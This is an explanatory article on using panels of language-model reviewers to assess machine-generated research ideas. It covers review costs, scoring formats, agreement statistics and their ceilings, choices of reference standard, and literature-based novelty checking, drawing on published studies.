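# AI Peer Review of Machine-Generated Ideas: Using Panels of Model Reviewers and Knowing How Far to Trust Them

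## What AI peer review is and how it works

AI peer review uses large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to assess research. A model reads a piece of work, writes criticism of it, and scores it or ranks it against other work. Some scientific conferences now use it on papers by human authors. Systems that produce research themselves also use it, with one model proposing ideas and others judging them.

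A model used as a reviewer is called a model reviewer, or LLM judge. Several model reviewers that assess the same item form a panel, and a rule combines their verdicts. A machine-generated idea is a research question, hypothesis or proposal that a model has written and nobody has yet tried.

### Why models review machine-generated work

Producing a research idea now costs very little. Reading it carefully takes an expert half an hour, and trying it can take weeks. Three studies report costs. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from a team led by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes a system that carries a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper and then reviews the result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language processing, and paid 79 experts to review some of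 them alongside ideas by people. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that study.

| Step | Time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine produces one paper, idea included | about 15 minutes | under $15 | Lu and colleagues, 2024 |
| Model reviews one paper | – | $0.25 to $0.50 | Lu and colleagues, 2024 |
| Expert reviews one idea | 32 minutes | $25 | Si and colleagues, 2024 |
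| Expert carries out one idea | 103 hours | about $2,660, plus computing | Si and colleagues, 2025 |
| Expert reviews the finished project | 52.5 minutes | $50 | Si and colleagues, 2025 |

In the 2024 study, only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas remained after the authors removed near-duplicates. Suppose a system has produced 200 distinct ideas and its owner has money to try ten. At these rates, trying all 200 would take more than 20,000 hours and cost about $532,000, while trying ten would cost about $27,000. Having three experts read every idea would take 320 hours and cost $15,000, more than half the cost of trying the ten ideas they would help choose. Three model reviews of every idea would cost at most $300.

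Suppose also that 20 of the 200 ideas would succeed if tried, and that nobody knows which. Ten ideas picked at random would include one success on average. A review process is useful to the extent that the ten ideas it picks include more successes than that.

### From grading chatbots to choosing experiments

The method began with chatbots, whose open-ended answers simple programs could not grade. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade such answers and compared its preferences with those of experts and the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It did much worse at grading mathematics. In 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. When given a reference solution,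 it made this mistake three times. New research ideas have no reference solution, so the fix that worked best for mathematics usually can't be used to review them.

In 2024 researchers applied the method to science. The AI Scientist wrote papers and then reviewed them by filling in the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Chain of Ideas* (2024) ran a tournament in which a model compared research ideas two at a time. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of a single judge, but for general chatbot answers rather than research.

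These early reviewers mostly ranked or graded finished work. More recent systems make review part of the loop that generates ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in May 2026) describes Google's version. Its agents (copies of a model with different instructions) propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the winners. The system then adds summaries of past criticism to the instructions for the next round. A reviewer's blind spot in such a system can therefore let a bad idea through and also shape the ideas that come after.

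Human conferences have also turned to model reviewers because they receive so many submissions. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's total. Its organisers added one model review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, and the system wrote all the model reviews in under 24 hours.

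### One review, step by step

One of the 200 ideas is to catch a chatbot's false statements by asking it every question in both English and Japanese and flagging the answers that disagree.

The generating system first writes up its idea using a fixed template. The one Si and colleagues used in 2024 had fields for a title, the problem, the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. Because readers may reward polish, the researchers also had a model rewrite every proposal in one style. In a small test afterwards, experts could tell the model's ideas from people's only half the time, no better than guessing.

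The reviewer receives this text along with a rubric that explains what to judge and what each score means. For example, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) prompts the model to act as an "extremely demanding scientific reviewer" and to score validity, feasibility, significance and clarity from 1 to 10. That prompt excludes novelty, which a separate prompt scores from 1 to 5 against related work.

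A reviewer needs to see the related papers to judge novelty. Co-Scientist first does a quick review without web search to discard plainly unsuitable hypotheses, then gives the rest a full review with search. Gottweis and colleagues measured the effect of search by giving the reviewer ideas that had already been published. Its average novelty score for them was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A reviewer working from memory could easily accept the two-language idea as new even if someone had published it years before.

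The reviewer then writes its criticism. In its most thorough review, Co-Scientist splits a hypothesis into assumptions, checks each one separately, and considers whether any false assumption invalidates the hypothesis or can be fixed. The two-language idea assumes that a chatbot's false answers differ between languages. A useful review would point out that the method will miss a popular myth if the chatbot repeats it in both languages.

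The criticism leads to a score. Lu and colleagues print one complete review from 2024 of a machine-written paper about a method for generating data. It lists three strengths, five weaknesses, including heavy computation and a narrow choice of datasets, and four questions for the author. The overall score is 5, compared with an average of about 6 for papers that NeurIPS accepts, and the verdict is "Reject". The review is reasonable, but Lu and colleagues, who know the field, found that a layer meant to enlarge the network's input left it the same size, a flaw the review only touched on.

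A model's review can vary from run to run, so systems often collect several. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the later version of the AI Scientist, in which five reviews go to a further run of the model. That run acts as the area chair, the conference official who weighs the reviews and decides. Five runs of one model may also all make the same mistake, which averaging their reviews would not correct.

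The last step is the decision, which is to accept or reject a paper or, for the 200 ideas, to choose a shortlist of ten. Co-Scientist gives scientists a ranked list, and they make the decision. In its study of leukaemia drugs, experts spent roughly three hours choosing what to test in the laboratory. According to Nature Asia (2026), the developers of Co-Scientist and of Robin, a similar system published on the same day, stress that a scientist stays involved.

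### What the reviewer is looking at, and what it is asked

A reviewer of an untested idea has little to check beyond the proposal and the existing literature. Experts also find such ideas hard to judge. When Si and colleagues had ideas carried out in 2025, the effectiveness scores of model-written ideas fell by 1.88 points on a ten-point scale between the first review and the review of the finished project, while those of human ideas fell by 0.05.

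A finished result, such as a proof or a program, is better suited to review than an idea because it can sometimes be checked without relying on opinion. A proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its own language, and a test suite runs the program. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks such evidence, with formal proof checkers at the top, executable tests below them, and a model's own opinion in the bottom band. Model reviewers matter most for results that proof checkers and tests cannot check, such as a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

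A complete paper combines claims, methods and data, so a reviewer can check them against each other. The machine-written paper above reports a "3.3% improvement" on one dataset even though the error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093. A reader can catch that mistake from the reported numbers. Other errors show up only in the code or the logs, and authors often don't release both. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had the random seeds or run records needed to repeat a result.

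Whatever the object, a reviewer may have to judge whether it is new, good, and correct. A correct result may not be new, so a reviewer that checks only correctness can count known results as discoveries. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's Gemini model over 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. A model screened the output, and human experts then judged it for correctness and novelty. The project settled the status of 13 problems. The system had found solutions that seemed new for five of them, and solutions to the other eight were already in the literature.

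Co-Scientist's reviewer shows the same split in its scores. With search on, it gave the published ideas 2.38 for novelty and 8.46 for correctness.

"Good" is the vaguest of these words. It covers whether an idea matters, whether anyone could carry it out and whether it is likely to work. It also overlaps with soundness, which is whether the method could support the claims. The two-language idea might be new and sound but catch too few errors to justify doubling the cost of every question.

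### Scoring one at a time or in pairs

In pointwise scoring, the reviewer scores each item separately, for example giving idea A a 7 and idea B a 6. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tests models this way on 1,381 research ideas, each with its related works and a five-point novelty rubric. Pointwise scoring needs only 200 reviews for 200 ideas, and in principle it can show that none of them is good. Its weakness is that models tend to use only a small part of the scale. In *From Replication to Redesign* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate conference submissions from 1 to 10, and most of the ratings were 6 or 7. If 120 of the 200 ideas get a 7, the scores are not enough to choose which ten to try.

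In a paired comparison, the reviewer sees two items and picks the better one. Si and colleagues chose this format in 2024 because models at the time predicted review scores poorly, but the best of them, given one accepted and one rejected paper, picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Models also tend to favour an item because of its position in the prompt, so *Chain of Ideas* judges each pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

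Comparing every pair of 200 ideas takes 19,900 judgments, or 39,800 if each pair is judged in both orders. A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, avoids most of these by pairing ideas that have similar records so far. Five rounds take 500 comparisons. Elo ratings, also from chess, move points from the loser to the winner after each match, with more points moved after an upset. Co-Scientist starts every hypothesis at a rating of 1200. *EvoScientist* (2026), another idea-generating system, uses Elo because it doesn't require calibrated absolute scores.

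Zhang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item *i* a hidden quality θ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

When two items of equal quality are compared, each wins half the time, and an item one unit better wins 73% of the time. A computer finds the quality scores that make the observed results most likely. For 7,158 submissions to one conference, comparing under 2% of all possible pairs gave a good ranking. The papers that the pairwise method would have accepted went on to average 20.0 citations, against 11.4 for those chosen by pointwise ratings and 8.6 for a random choice. The test was uneven, because at 100,000 comparisons each paper has been read about 28 times, while the pointwise system gave each paper three reviews and a summary. Citations are also a rough measure of quality.

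Comparing ideas in pairs also does not make a model's judgments match an expert's. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested 14 models against more than 6,000 paired comparisons by active researchers and found that the models persistently disagreed with the researchers, most of all about feasibility. Rankings are also only relative, so a tournament will produce a top ten even if all 200 ideas are hopeless.

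### Measuring agreement

Researchers judge how far to trust a reviewer by comparing its verdicts with someone else's. For scores, the usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose one reviewer gives four ideas 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1, even though the second reviewer is far more generous to the weak ideas. Correlation is therefore suitable for checking how a reviewer ranks ideas, but it is a poor guide when ideas have to reach a fixed pass mark.

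Scoring each criterion separately can also show what the overall score reflects. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the experts' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. An idea's overall score therefore gave almost no information about whether it could be carried out.

Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their model's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while two individual human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with each other. These correlations aren't directly comparable, because an average of several people's scores is steadier than one person's and so easier to match. If reviewers are interchangeable and each paper has three or four, one more human's scores would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.21 to 0.24 with the average.

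For yes-or-no verdicts the simplest measure is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and it can flatter a useless reviewer. In the 2017–2024 papers that Lu and colleagues used for their *Nature* article, a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

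κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If two reviewers each pick ten of the 200 ideas at random, they will still agree on about 181 ideas, or 90.5%, because both leave out nearly everything. If they have four picks in common, they agree on those four and on the 184 that neither picked, which makes 94%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. The 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported for chatbot answers is also raw agreement, but if either of two answers is equally likely to win, chance accounts for only 50% and kappa is 0.6, so that 80% is stronger agreement than the reviewers' 94%.

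## Choosing a standard to measure model reviewers against

A reviewer's agreement figure means little without knowing the reference standard, which is whatever the reviewer's verdicts are checked against. Six kinds of reference standard are in common use.

| Standard | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores | Whether the reviewer ranks work as specialists do | Whether the specialists are right |
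| Acceptance decisions | Whether the reviewer picks the papers a conference picked | The merit of ideas that nobody has written up as papers |
| Citations | How much later researchers used a paper | Whether it is correct, or what neglected work was worth |
| Planted errors | The share of known flaws the reviewer catches | Its record on kinds of flaw that nobody planted |
| Formal proof | That a theorem follows from its assumptions | Whether the theorem is new or worth proving |
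| Results of carrying out the idea | Whether it worked in that attempt | What the untried ideas would have done |

Planted errors and formal proof are the most reliable standards, but they require finished work. Reviews of 200 untried ideas can be checked against people's opinions now or against results once the ideas have been tried.

### How often human reviewers disagree

Conference decisions are a convenient standard because they are plentiful and often public, but two committees can reach different decisions on the same paper. NeurIPS has twice measured how often this happens. In 2014, the chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 26% of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

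The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, and that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa is about 0.34. Each committee accepted about 23% of papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched either committee's decisions about 77% of the time, as often as the other committee of experts did.

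The committees agreed even less on the very best papers. One chose 29 for talks or other special billing and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Each list held about 3% of submissions, which is a little more selective than choosing ten ideas from 200. The comparison isn't exact, because chairs award these places partly for broad appeal, but the small overlap is still a reason not to test a shortlist of ten against one committee's favourites.

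There is no clear sign that the problem has grown since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The estimated disagreement was 20–25%, with no robust trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement, since it gave 21.9% when checked against the 2021 experiment, where the real figure was 26.6% excluding withdrawn papers.

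Comparing verdicts also doesn't test the reasons behind them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore had experts grade each criticism. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. This method is slow, at nearly ten minutes per criticism, and it can't expose a flaw that every reviewer missed. But it does show whether a reviewer rejected a paper for a real flaw or an imaginary one.

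### Untried ideas are harder still

The best-known test of expert opinion on machine-generated ideas is the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, though it is now dated because its machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 104 language-processing researchers who took part, 49 each wrote an idea and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing their source (24 did both). The reviewers saw 49 human ideas, 49 model ideas that the model itself had ranked highest, and 49 model ideas that one author had picked by hand. Topics and format were the same across groups.

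Across 298 reviews, the ideas the model itself ranked highest averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. Model ideas picked by hand averaged 5.81. The model's top-ranked ideas scored slightly lower than the human ideas on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but chance could easily produce that difference. The human ideas were not their authors' best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of theirs during the study, and on average the writers placed them at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

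To measure how well the reviewers agreed, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked those picks against the other half. Agreement was 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021. The best model judge agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, and the AI Scientist's reviewer agreed 43.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

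Experts still disagree. In *Ideation Arena*, 1,675 queries had at least two expert judges, who agreed on which idea was better overall only 56.8% of the time, with ties allowed.

Researchers also score the same idea differently when they rate it again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas on nine scales twice, typically about three weeks apart. One of the seven ideas, written by people, was the same in both rounds, and the researchers didn't know it would reappear. The test-retest reliability of its overall score, where 1 would mean identical scores, was about 0.59 to 0.74 depending on the analysis. At the lower figure, one person's score has to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 before the change clearly exceeds noise.

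The study's title claims more than that. The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the evidence for a general drift is weak. The evidence for noise is much stronger, though it comes from one repeated idea per person.

This noise can mislead anyone who tunes a model reviewer to a single round of ratings. Between the two rounds, the researchers adjusted a model judge to match the first-round scores and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but after the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference was a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without the repeated idea, the 0.29 would have looked like progress, when tuning may have helped only a little or not at all.

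### The ceiling on agreement

If experts are this noisy, even a perfect judge can't agree with them perfectly. How high could it get? Suppose, purely for illustration, that two experts' scores correlate at 0.57. Write expert *j*'s score for idea *i* as

X_ij = T_i + e_ij.

T is the part of the score that experts share, the value their average would settle on if enough of them scored the idea. The second term, e, is that expert's own error. Assume that errors are independent of T and of each other, and equally large for every expert. Then two experts have only T in common, and the correlation between them is

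r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)).

A correlation of 0.57 therefore means that 57% of the variation in one expert's scores is shared with other experts. A perfect judge would report T itself, and its scores would correlate with one expert's at √r = √0.57 ≈ 0.75.

Averaging several experts makes the standard better because their errors partly cancel. With *k* experts the error variance falls to var(e)/k, and the reliability of their mean is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

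r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

For three experts, this is 1.71 / 2.14, or 0.80. A perfect judge's correlation with their mean is the square root of that, about 0.89. By the same algebra, one more expert's correlation with that mean would be √(r·r_k).

| Standard | One more expert | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Mean of three experts | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Mean of seven experts | 0.72 | 0.95 |

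A model that correlates at 0.57 with a single expert has therefore done as well as another expert would. That is useful, but well short of 0.75. If the 0.57 is instead a correlation with the mean of three experts, the model has done worse than a single expert, who would get 0.67. Comparisons in the literature often mix up these two cases.

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) scores the novelty of 98 ideas from the 2024 study with an automated method and reports a correlation of 0.37 with the averaged expert scores. It calls this close to the practical upper bound because pairs of experts agree about equally well. But each average combines two to four reviewers, so if the correlation between two experts is 0.37, a perfect method would reach roughly 0.73 to 0.84. The method gets about half that. Small samples also make such results imprecise. A panel of models in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026)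 reached a correlation of about 0.39 on 98 proposals, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.55.

Another reason not to treat a model that matches an expert as a replacement for experts is that it may be more consistent than people while relying on misleading cues, as Si and colleagues warned in 2024. Suppose a model adds a point whenever a proposal sounds ambitious. Its correlation with one expert might still be 0.57, but averaging more runs would not remove that error, while averaging more experts' scores would cancel out much of theirs.

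The ceiling also depends on its assumptions, and the one most likely to fail is that reviewers' errors are independent. Using the NeurIPS data, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in a reviewer's score, after correcting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer was, was shared with the paper's other reviewers. If the remaining errors were independent, the mean scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. A likely explanation is that reviewers on a committee read each other's comments and move closer together, so some of their agreement is shared error. Anyone collecting expert scores as a standard should have the experts score separately and keep the scores from before any discussion.

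Experts can also share a mistake without talking to each other. If they all overrate fashionable topics, that error becomes part of T. A model with the same taste could then score above the supposed ceiling, while one that judged the ideas correctly would score below it. Adding more experts doesn't fix this. As Cortes and Lawrence illustrate, two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

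### What changes when someone tries the idea

The way to find such shared errors is to carry the ideas out. In their 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the earlier study, 24 written by the model and 19 by people. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

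| Average score out of 10 | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After the experiments, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas went from leading on all four to trailing on all four, but none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study therefore doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. The larger fall does mean that the first round of experts had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones.

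The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see the results, as well as missing baselines and high computing costs that few of them had raised earlier. Some of the model's proposals also called for studies with native speakers or other human judges, and in six cases the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

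For someone choosing ten ideas to try, the most worrying finding is that the scores an idea received before and after it was tried were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the model's ideas, the two sets of excitement scores had a moderate negative correlation. These correlations are very imprecise because they come from 24 ideas with a handful of reviews each. Even so, a model reviewer that reproduced the first-round scores perfectly might not help much in finding the ideas that work.

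Execution is a better standard than first impressions, but it still involves opinion, because experts scored the finished projects. The results also depend on the person carrying out the idea. Here the two groups of projects had nearly identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, so poorer execution is unlikely to explain the gap. All the ideas were ways of prompting language models, which one person can test in three months. There is no comparable evidence for ideas that need a laboratory or a large training run.

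### Citations and later impact

Citations are free to collect and don't require a recruited panel, but they take years to arrive and they measure attention. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, though one rejected paper went on to collect more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Part of the difference between the correlations may arise because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation.

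Model scores may track citations better than they track human reviewers' scores. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested nine openly available models on published papers and found correlations of only about 0.15 with human scores, and stronger ones with later measures such as five-year citation counts. The models' scores may reflect merit that reviewers miss, but the models may also have learned which papers were famous, because a paper with five years of citations was public long before they were trained. A fair test needs papers that appeared after the model's training data ends.

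An untried idea has no citations, so *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored ideas using later papers that closely matched them. A model wrote 200 ideas, half with a literature search limited to papers from before June 2023 and half with no search. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. Each paper's score was based on its citations and whether a leading conference had published it. An idea received the highest score among its close matches, or zero if it had none.

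The ideas written with search averaged 0.297 on this measure and the others 0.119. A model judge scored the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with search, the judge's novelty scores correlated at −0.29 with the later-impact score. Jiang takes this as evidence that models overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

That may be true, but the measure would tend to produce a negative correlation anyway. An early proposal of the two-language method for catching false statements would score well if someone else published the method in 2024, but would score zero if nobody else ever thought of it, however good it was. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. Also, the model that wrote the ideas had training data up to December 2023, so it could have seen some of the "future" papers it was supposed to anticipate.

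*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) moves further from real outcomes by using a model trained to predict citations as a stand-in for an idea's value. That model agreed with human judgments of impact 76.7% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80.0% of the time. Both figures again measure agreement with people's opinions, since nobody had waited to see what impact the ideas had.

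### Matching the standard to the decision

Model reviewers should be measured against the standard closest to the result the decision is meant to produce. A substitute that is easier to obtain is acceptable only after it has been checked against that result on some cases.

If the decision is which ten of 200 ideas to try, the standard is how the ideas turn out when people try them. Until those results exist, expert scores have to stand in. Several experts should score the ideas separately, on the criterion that matters (effectiveness, say, rather than overall appeal). Three experts on each of 50 ideas would cost about $3,750 at the 2024 study's rate. If any two experts' scores correlate at 0.57, as assumed above, the ceiling on the model's correlation with their average score would be near 0.89. The report on the model should give its correlation alongside that ceiling and the correlation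 one more expert would reach. The experts should also score a few unchanged ideas again later, to measure the noise in their own scores. As soon as the first ideas have been tried, their results should start to replace the expert scores. The trials need to include some ideas the model ranked low, to show which ones it wrongly rejected.

If a conference wants a model to predict its decisions, past decisions are the right standard, and the fair comparison is between the model's agreement with them and a second committee's, both measured by kappa. If the question is whether a finished result is correct, popularity is irrelevant, and the standard should be a formal proof or a test with known errors wherever possible. Citations suit a funder who cares about influence and can wait years, but they are a poor standard for a reviewer whose job is to find good ideas that nobody else is pursuing.

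## Judging whether an idea is new

Novelty is how far an idea differs from what others have published. A reviewer can partly settle it by searching the literature, which is harder to do for the other merits of an untried idea. Finding an earlier paper that contains the idea shows that it isn't new. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the idea is new, because the search may have missed a paper.

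### The procedure

The reviewer first breaks the idea into claims, because an earlier paper may contain only some of them. The two-language idea, for example, contains one claim about how chatbots behave and another about how to catch their errors. If an earlier paper reports that false answers differ between languages but doesn't use the difference to flag them, only the first claim is old.

The search for each claim has to match meaning as well as keywords. A keyword search for "false statements" and "Japanese" would miss a paper that called the same method "cross-lingual consistency checking" and tested it on French. Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two searches together return far more papers than a reviewer can compare closely, so a further step re-ranks them and keeps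 the few most likely to overlap with the idea. The reviewer compares each claim with those papers, cites the closest passage and states what remains new before giving a score.

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a system along these lines called the Idea Novelty Checker. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes search queries from the idea, using keywords and titles that a paper on the subject might have. The system sends them to Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific papers.
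2. The system also submits the whole idea to a search that matches it against passages of about 500 words from inside papers. If the idea grew out of particular papers, the system adds others related to those.
3. An embedding model compares the idea with every paper found, and the system keeps the closest 100.
4. A language model re-ranks these by facet. Papers that share the idea's field of application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation come first, and those that share only some of these come lower. The top ten go forward.
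5. A language model reads the idea, the titles and abstracts of the ten papers, and 15 examples labelled by experts. It answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives reasons that cite the papers.

The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. A new combination of these or a new field of application also counts. This is a lenient standard, since an old method with a new validation test would pass.

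Shahid and colleagues tested the last step on 32 ideas, giving every method the same ten papers. The checker's labels matched the experts' on 26 ideas, with a kappa of 0.59. Labels from a prompt in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues matched on 25, with a kappa of 0.52. The paper reports about 13% higher agreement than that prompt, a difference of one idea. The experts were the paper's first two authors. They labelled both the 15 examples and the test ideas, which gives the checker an advantage.

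### How a missed paper becomes a false verdict

Under the checker's definition, a paper can count against an idea only if the search finds it. Adding a paper to the ten papers found can change the verdict from "novel" to "not novel" but should never do the reverse. Search failures therefore bias the verdict towards "novel".

Suppose that 60 of the 200 ideas are already in print. The search puts the earlier paper among the final ten for 70% of them, and the model recognises the overlap 90% of the time when it is given the paper. It therefore catches 63% (0.7 × 0.9) of the ideas already in print, or 38 of the 60, and passes the other 22. If it also passes 80% of the 140 new ideas, it labels 134 ideas "novel", and 16% of those are already in print. If the search finds the earlier paper only 30% of the time, 44 of the 60 pass, and they make up 28% of the "novel" verdicts. A better model can't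 fix this, because with the weaker search even one that never missed an overlap would pass 42 of the 60, unless it recalled the missing papers.

Choosing by novelty score makes the problem worse. An owner who takes the ten highest-scoring ideas out of 200 is partly selecting ideas whose predecessors the search failed to find. An old idea in unusual vocabulary is especially likely to be among the ten, because the unusual words keep the search from finding earlier versions and also make the idea sound original.

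A novelty checker should report separately when its search returns nothing or when it reaches no decision. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* leaves ideas with empty searches out of its novelty averages instead of giving them full marks. In the test by Shahid and colleagues, the AI Scientist's novelty prompt reached no decision on 18 of the 32 ideas, so a default rule settled those verdicts. Their paper gives that default as "novel" in one place and "not novel" in another.

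### Evidence that searches fail

Shahid and colleagues measured how much each stage of the search matters, using 58 ideas that were not new. Thirteen came from their test set and 45 from published papers on language processing.

| Search used | Correctly called "not novel", out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52 |
| Re-ranking by general relevance instead of by facet | 8 |
| Embeddings only, no re-ranking | 6 |
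| Passage search only | 5 |
| Keyword search only | 3 |

The top two systems in the table retrieved similar papers. On average, eight of the ten papers chosen by general relevance were also on the full system's list. Most of the verdicts therefore seem to have depended on one or two papers per idea, which makes sense if a single paper is usually enough to show that an idea is old. The drop from 52 to 8 is so steep that the test should be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the drop. Because all 58 ideas were old, the test also measures only how often a checker mistakes an old idea for a new one, and a checker that rejected every idea would have scored 100%.

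Experts miss earlier papers too. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked experts to trace model-written research documents back to existing work, instead of rating how novel they seemed. The experts found significant plagiarism, which automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching. Some of the copied work had passed several layers of filtering and expert review. Gupta and Pruthi generated proposals with Si's public code, and in Si's own study, experts rated model ideas as more novel than human ones. An expert who hasn't read the source can't recognise the copy, so a high novelty rating doesn't rule out copying.

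In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the database of these problems, replied that "open" in the database meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the post. The model's literature search had worked well, and the mistake was to treat the "open" label as proof that no solution existed. The later Gemini project on the same database avoided this mistake by having experts check the literature.

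### How model verdicts compare with experts'

Even after a perfect search, someone has to decide how different an idea must be to count as new. *Is this Idea Novel?*, a benchmark also known as RINoBench, tests this judgment separately from search by giving models the related work. The ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 whose reviewers gave novelty scores within one point of each other. Each idea comes with the titles and abstracts of about 25 works the paper cites. Seven models scored 277 of the ideas from 1 to 5 and explained their scores.

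The models' reasons were much like the experts'. GPT-5, the newest model tested, covered 90% of the experts' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Fewer than 1% of its own points lacked support in the material supplied. But its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, a larger error than the 0.86 that would result from giving every idea a 3. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that experts had given the lowest score.

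A reviewer can give sound reasons and still assign an inaccurate novelty score, because the reasons don't determine the score. Two reviewers can agree that method A is known, that method B is known and that nobody has combined them, yet one can give the idea a 2 and the other a 4. The list of overlapping papers in a novelty report can therefore be useful even when the score isn't.

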